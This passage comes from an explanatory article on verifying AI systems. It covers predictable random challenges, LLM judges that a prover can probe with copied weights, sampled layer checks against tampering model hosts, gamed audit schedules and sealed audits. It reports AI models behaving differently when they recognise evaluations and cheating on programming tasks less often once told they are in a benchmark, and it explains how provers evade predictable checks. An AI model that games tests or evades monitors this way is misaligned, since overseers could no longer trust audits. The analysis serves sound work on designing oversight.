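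That doesn't make NumPy's generator safe. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that uses algebra and the generator's published constants to recover its state from 64 outputs, in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. A capable prover would use that attack instead of training a network. The network experiments still show that a learner can find this sort of structure without being given the formula.

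The sampler inside a language model may also use a weak generator or a short seed. The prover sees only the verifier's words, but it can use the weights to work out the range in which each random number fell. In the earlier example with three tokens, the second token shows that u was between 0.5 and 0.8. If the seed has 32 bits and the prover knows how the sampler uses its generator, it can try all 4.3 billion seeds and keep those whose numbers fall in the right ranges. Forty tokens that each had a probability of about 1/2 are normally enough to leave only the true seed. At a billion seeds per second, the search takes a few seconds.

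None of this extends to cryptographic generators. By definition, no efficient program can tell their output from true randomness, and a trained network is an efficient program. If it could guess the next bit correctly even 51 percent of the time, counting its correct guesses over tens of thousands of bits would be enough to tell the output from true randomness.

Nobody has proved that any particular generator meets the definition, so this has to be assumed. But the experiments give no reason to doubt it, because the networks succeeded by exploiting short cycles and other simple regularities that a cryptographic generator is designed not to have. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographic generators to future work.

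### Fresh randomness from outside

Now suppose that ordinary software uses physical noise to draw a number from 1 to 100 after the prover has committed to its contract. The software draws 63 and prompts the model to ask about passage 63. The prover can use its copy of the weights to predict how the model will phrase the question, but not which number will be drawn. Before the draw, each passage has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, and a prover with a million times as much computing power would assign the same probabilities.

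The outside number has to determine the question directly. Feeding physical noise into the token sampler is not enough, because GPT-4o would still map most values of u to 42. It is also safer for the software to translate the number into a question by a fixed rule. Gu and colleagues found that strong models convert a supplied random seed into the right distribution quite well, but can fail when the conversion is complicated.

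The prover's capability matters if the verifier draws a challenge early and has to hide it, or stretches a short secret seed into many challenges. In both cases, secrecy depends on some computation being too hard for the prover.

Such a judgement can change, as a result from July 2026 shows. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic said the model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026), HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

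HAWK is a signature scheme, so the attack on it does not reveal any verifier's coins. It was also only a candidate that nobody had deployed, while the most common ciphers and hash functions have withstood attacks for much longer. But the evidence that a challenge is hidden, like the evidence for HAWK's security, is that many people have looked for an attack and not found one. That evidence is weaker when the prover can search better than those people.

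A designer can partly allow for this with a larger margin. If an attack halved a strength of 128 bits, the prover would need about 2^64 steps, which a million machines doing a billion steps per second could finish in about five hours. Halving 256 bits would leave 128, which is far out of reach. A verifier that draws each challenge after the prover has committed doesn't need to hide the challenge, though it may still rely on cryptography to stop the prover from changing its commitment.

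### Faults in judgement

Even a perfectly random question doesn't help if the verifier accepts a bad answer to it. Suppose each check has a probability q of landing on a flaw, and the verifier then overlooks the flaw with probability b. If its mistakes are independent, a false claim passes k checks with probability

(1 − q(1 − b))^k.

With q = 5 percent and 200 checks, the probability that a flawed claim passes is about 1 in 28,500 if the verifier never errs. If the verifier misses half the flaws in what it checks, the probability rises to about 1 in 160, though more checks can lower it again. If it misses all of them, the claim always passes, no matter how many checks it makes or how unpredictable its coin flips are.

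The weights help a dishonest prover most by letting it privately try thousands of wordings on its copy of the verifier, looking for one that makes the verifier accept a flaw every time. A more capable prover will probably find one sooner. In Freivalds' check there is no such wording to find, because the verifier just checks whether two lists of numbers match.

Asking a language model for several verdicts may not help much. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in the role of a described person, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57 percent of combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. They point out that people who use language models as judges often treat repeated ratings as independent draws. If the model keeps giving the same answer, a majority vote won't correct that answer when it is wrong.

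The prover may also influence the verdict by means unrelated to the evidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test of whether the model Qwen3.6-27B changes an ethical judgement to agree with a view the user has stated. If a verifier does this, a prover could exploit it by stating its view in every answer, whichever question the verifier drew.

### Predicting a model without its weights

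The same paper reports how well one model can predict another. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to act as a separate "observer", with the same weights, that answers questions about the model's own behaviour. The test questions included whether the model had lied, flattered the user or tried to cheat on a programming task. The score is the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen case of the behaviour above a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

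| Who answers the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer that shares the model's weights | 0.907 |
| Outside model that only reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Size alone therefore did not make up for the missing weights. The low scores of the two trained outside models may partly reflect their training, since another outside model did better just by reading the transcript. The tests also mostly concern what a model has already done, while a prover needs to predict the verifier's next question. A prover that has the weights doesn't need a trained observer, because it can run its copy of the verifier a thousand times and count how often each question comes up.

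A model can't reliably predict another model's choices from its own. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both favoured 42, but the other four models favoured 73, 47, 53 and 1. A prover without the weights would usually predict the verifier better by observing it for a while, as the attacker in the server experiment did.

### Known code and unknown error

The argument that stolen weights do no harm starts from the definition of soundness, which already allows for a prover that has read the verifier's program, weights included. A verifier that picks question 42 78 percent of the time has a high soundness error even if nobody has seen its weights, because one possible strategy for the prover is to prepare for that question. Keeping the weights secret makes the error harder to notice but doesn't reduce it. On this view, developers should publish the verifier so that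 honest people can find and fix its faults.

The counterargument is that this guarantee is only as good as the known bound on the error, and for most AI verifiers no bound is known. For example, nobody can calculate the highest success rate that any prover could achieve against a language model that judges legal contracts. Developers know only how often the model caught the provers they tried. Access to the weights doesn't change the theoretical maximum, but it can make a real prover much more likely to find a strategy that comes close to it. A verifier that performed well in every test might therefore fail against a prover that has practised on a copy.

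Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different verifiers. The developer can publish everything if the coins are fresh, software picks the questions, and the check is exact. If the verifier relies on a language model's judgement and nobody knows its soundness error, secret weights offer some protection, but the developer cannot say how much and loses it if the weights leak.

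## Tests of predictable and random audits of AI systems

Checking everything an AI system does usually takes too many resources, so auditors check a sample. The audited party may know how the auditor chooses that sample, just as a prover may hold a copy of the verifier's weights. Three papers from 2026 examine how much this knowledge helps the audited party. One tests attacks on real language models, and the other two simulate audits.

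### Checking some layers of a language model

A customer who pays a cloud company to run a large language model sees only the text it returns. The company could run a cheaper model to save money or tamper with the answer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that doesn't require the customer to rerun the model.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The company, as the prover, runs the model and commits to the numbers the layers produce. The verifier then selects some layers, asks for some of their numbers, and recomputes those numbers from the layers' inputs and the published weights, allowing for rounding. For the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA2, a run takes about 10 seconds, the proof adds about 99 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12 milliseconds.

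An earlier method, TOPLOC, always checks the last layer. An attacker who knows this can tamper with earlier layers and keep the last one nearly unchanged. In one test, a company secretly used 4-bit arithmetic while claiming to use 16-bit. TOPLOC detected 62 percent of these cases, and the new method detected 90 percent. The two methods also compute different things, so the gap is not due to the choice of layers alone.

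Baser and colleagues first consider checking a fixed list of layers. They score each layer by its size and by a statistic of its weights that indicates how strongly a disturbance in that layer would affect the output. The verifier checks the set of layers with the highest total score within its resource limit. But a prover that knows the rule can compute the same list and make its changes in other layers.

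They therefore mixed the fixed list with random selection. After the prover commits, the verifier uses the fixed list with probability γ and otherwise picks a random set of layers within its budget. The prover in their experiment knows γ, the scores and the budget, but not the outcome of the draw. It changes layers outside the list if the verifier always uses the list, and attacks the layers with the most influence on the output if selection is fully random, since any layer could then be checked.

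| Probability of using the fixed list (γ) | Attacks missed | Share of missed attacks that changed the output | Attacks that were missed and changed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.82% | 53.6% | 10.62% |
| 0.25 | 22.86% | 29.7% | 6.80% |
| 0.5 | 35.12% | 15.3% | 5.38% |
| 0.75 | 62.70% | 6.63% | 4.16% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.98% | 3.98% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The fixed list does best by that measure because it covers the layers where tampering matters most and few of the changes made elsewhere affected the output, though it never catches a change outside the list. Random selection misses only about a fifth of the attacks, but more than half of those it misses change the output.

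The 3.98 percent figure probably makes the fixed list look more secure than it is. It is an average over attacks, most of which achieved nothing, and a prover can run the altered model privately before committing. If each attempt has a 3.98 percent chance of changing the output, the prover needs about 25 attempts on average to find a change that works. It can then submit that change, and the fixed list will miss it every time. Baser and colleagues describe the results as evidence about this family of attacks, not a proof against every prover that adapts to the policy.

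### The floor that random selection provides

Any random share guarantees a minimum chance of checking each layer. If the random selection includes every layer with probability at least c, the mixed policy checks every layer with probability at least

(1 − γ) × c,

whatever the prover knows about the policy. This floor is above zero whenever γ is below 1 and the budget is large enough to check any single layer.

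The size of c depends on how the verifier randomises. Suppose a model has 10 layers that take equal compute, and the verifier can check up to three in a row. It has 28 options: eight runs of three layers, nine pairs, ten single layers, and checking nothing. If it picks one uniformly at random, layer 5 is in six of the options but layer 1 is in only three. So c is 3/28, or about 11 percent, and a prover that knows the policy would tamper with the first or last layer.

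With the same budget, the verifier could raise c to 25 percent by picking one of the runs 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 8–10, each with probability 1/4. Baser and colleagues note that their proof of the floor holds for any distribution over the selections that fit the budget.

The verifier can select a layer and still miss the error in it. If 1 percent of a layer's numbers are wrong and the verifier samples 300 of the layer's numbers, it finds an error with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With γ = 0.5 and c = 25 percent, the chance of catching the prover in a single run is then at least 12 percent. If the prover tampers with 50 runs and the verifier makes a new random draw for each, the prover escapes every time with probability at most about 0.2 percent. With the fixed list, the prover could keep tampering outside it indefinitely without being caught.

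To audit outsourced training, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also has the provider commit to its training record before anyone draws the stretches of training to rerun.

### Published and private schedules

An auditor may also choose when to check. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 about its system in each of 12 rounds. The rounds stand for six years of half-yearly reports, a rhythm taken from European rules for large online platforms. In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true figure and objects if the report is further off than sampling error would explain. For a report of 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the limit is

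1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031.

A company that overstates its figure by 0.05 therefore fails any audit of a report based on 1,000 cases. The table compares a company that does this in every round with one that reads the published schedule and overstates only in rounds without an audit.

| Published schedule | Overstates in every round | Overstates only in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | Caught after 5 rounds | Never caught |
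| Every third round | Caught after 2 rounds | Never caught |
| Four random rounds | Caught after 1.3 rounds on average | Never caught |
| Every fourth round, then every round once a large gap appears | Caught after 4 rounds | Never caught |

The random schedule does no better than the regular one against the company that reads it, because the auditor published the schedule before the company chose its reports. Under either schedule, the company can report false figures in eight rounds without being caught.

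Burnat and Davidson then had the auditor announce that it would check four random rounds without revealing which. The company either overstated in every round or guessed which four would be checked and reported honestly in those. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 simulated runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

A company that guesses which four rounds will be audited and lies in the other eight escapes only if all four guesses are correct, a probability of 1 in 495. A company that lies less often is much more likely to escape. The probability is 67 percent (8/12) if it overstates in one round, 42 percent if it does so in two, and 25 percent in three. The benchmark did not include a company that lies this rarely. It also assigns no gains or penalties, so it cannot show whether a one-in-three chance of getting caught would deter anyone.

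Random timing doesn't help if the evidence in an audited round is weak. In another set of runs, the company based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which raises the limit to 0.098 for a report of 0.5. An overstatement of 0.05 then passes even in an audited round, so none of the single, regular or random schedules caught it. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught it at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company with few cases to report.

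Burnat and Davidson did not fit their simulation to data from real companies. It shows how certain policies perform against certain strategies, but not how often companies use those strategies.

### Sealed audits

To keep its choice private, the auditor has to hide it from the audited party and still be able to prove later that it didn't change it. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes doing this with a commitment. The auditor checks real traffic instead of specially written tests, which an AI system might recognise and handle more carefully:

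1. Before the traffic arrives, the auditor picks a random subset of the coming requests, such as 59 of the next 10,000, and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. The system handles all the requests as usual.
3. Independent reviewers judge how it handled the requests on the list.
4. The auditor opens the commitment, so that everyone can see that it used the original list.

Here the auditor, not the prover, commits to the list of sampled requests. If the system acts only on what it has observed and on public information, a request is equally likely to fail whether or not it is on the list. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in real use.

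For ordinary tests, deVadoss assumes that the system recognises each one with probability d, and that recognition lowers its chance of failing by a fraction ε. A true failure rate p then shows up as p(1 − dε). If the auditor certifies the system when at most k of n tests fail, the probability of certifying it is

Pr[Bin(n, p(1 − dε)) ≤ k],

where Bin(n, q) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability q. When p is above the tolerated rate, this is the probability of a wrong certificate.

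Suppose that the tolerated failure rate is 5 percent, and the auditor takes 59 samples and allows no failures. A system exactly at the limit passes with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.9 percent. (With 58 samples it would be just over 5 percent.) Now take a system that really fails 10 percent of the time. A sealed audit wrongly certifies it with probability

0.90^59 ≈ 0.2 percent.

If the system recognises every test and avoids nine out of ten failures on them, its observed failure rate is 1 percent, and the probability of a wrong certificate rises to

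0.99^59 ≈ 55 percent.

A larger sample makes this worse because it measures the wrong failure rate more precisely. The rule used in deVadoss's simulations certifies a system that fails at most 11 of 400 samples. Under that rule, the sealed audit would certify this system about twice in 100 million audits, while the recognisable test would certify it about 99.9 percent of the time.

deVadoss's own table uses a milder effect, in which recognition prevents 60 percent of failures. It gives the probability of a wrong certificate for 400 samples and a tolerated rate of 5 percent:

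| True failure rate | Sealed audit | Recognises 25% of tests | Recognises 50% | Recognises 75% | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| 8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 12.2% |

All the evidence in the paper is synthetic, and deVadoss did not test any language model. The table shows how misleading an audit would be for given values of d and ε, but not what those values are for real systems. As a next step, deVadoss proposes measuring the effect by auditing a real software agent with and without clues about which episodes count.

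Like any challenge drawn early, the list must stay secret until the system has handled the requests. If there were a complete, unalterable record of every request, the auditor could instead draw the sample afterwards with public random numbers.

The system must not be able to see the reviewers' work while it is still handling requests. A company that controls the reviewers can also decide the result, regardless of the sample.

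A sealed audit also measures only the average failure rate. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15 percent of the time for a group that makes up 1 percent of the traffic, and 2 percent of the time for everyone else. The average is about 2.1 percent, and an audit of 400 random requests certifies the system 85 percent of the time. Certifying the group separately would take about 312 requests from that group, or about 31,200 requests overall. A system whose failures are concentrated in a rare type of request can therefore pass a random audit even if nobody predicts the draw.

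### Deployed models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test has in effect learned the outcome of the verifier's draw, because it knows whether its work is being checked. If tests look different from real work, it can do this without the verifier's code or coins. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of its new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites similar evidence from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the card includes almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's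 behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Adding a sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, though peralice calls the result very tentative. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found instead that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and naming the wrong objective made them worse. A recognisable test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, while a random sample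 of real traffic avoids both errors as long as the model cannot tell which requests are in it.
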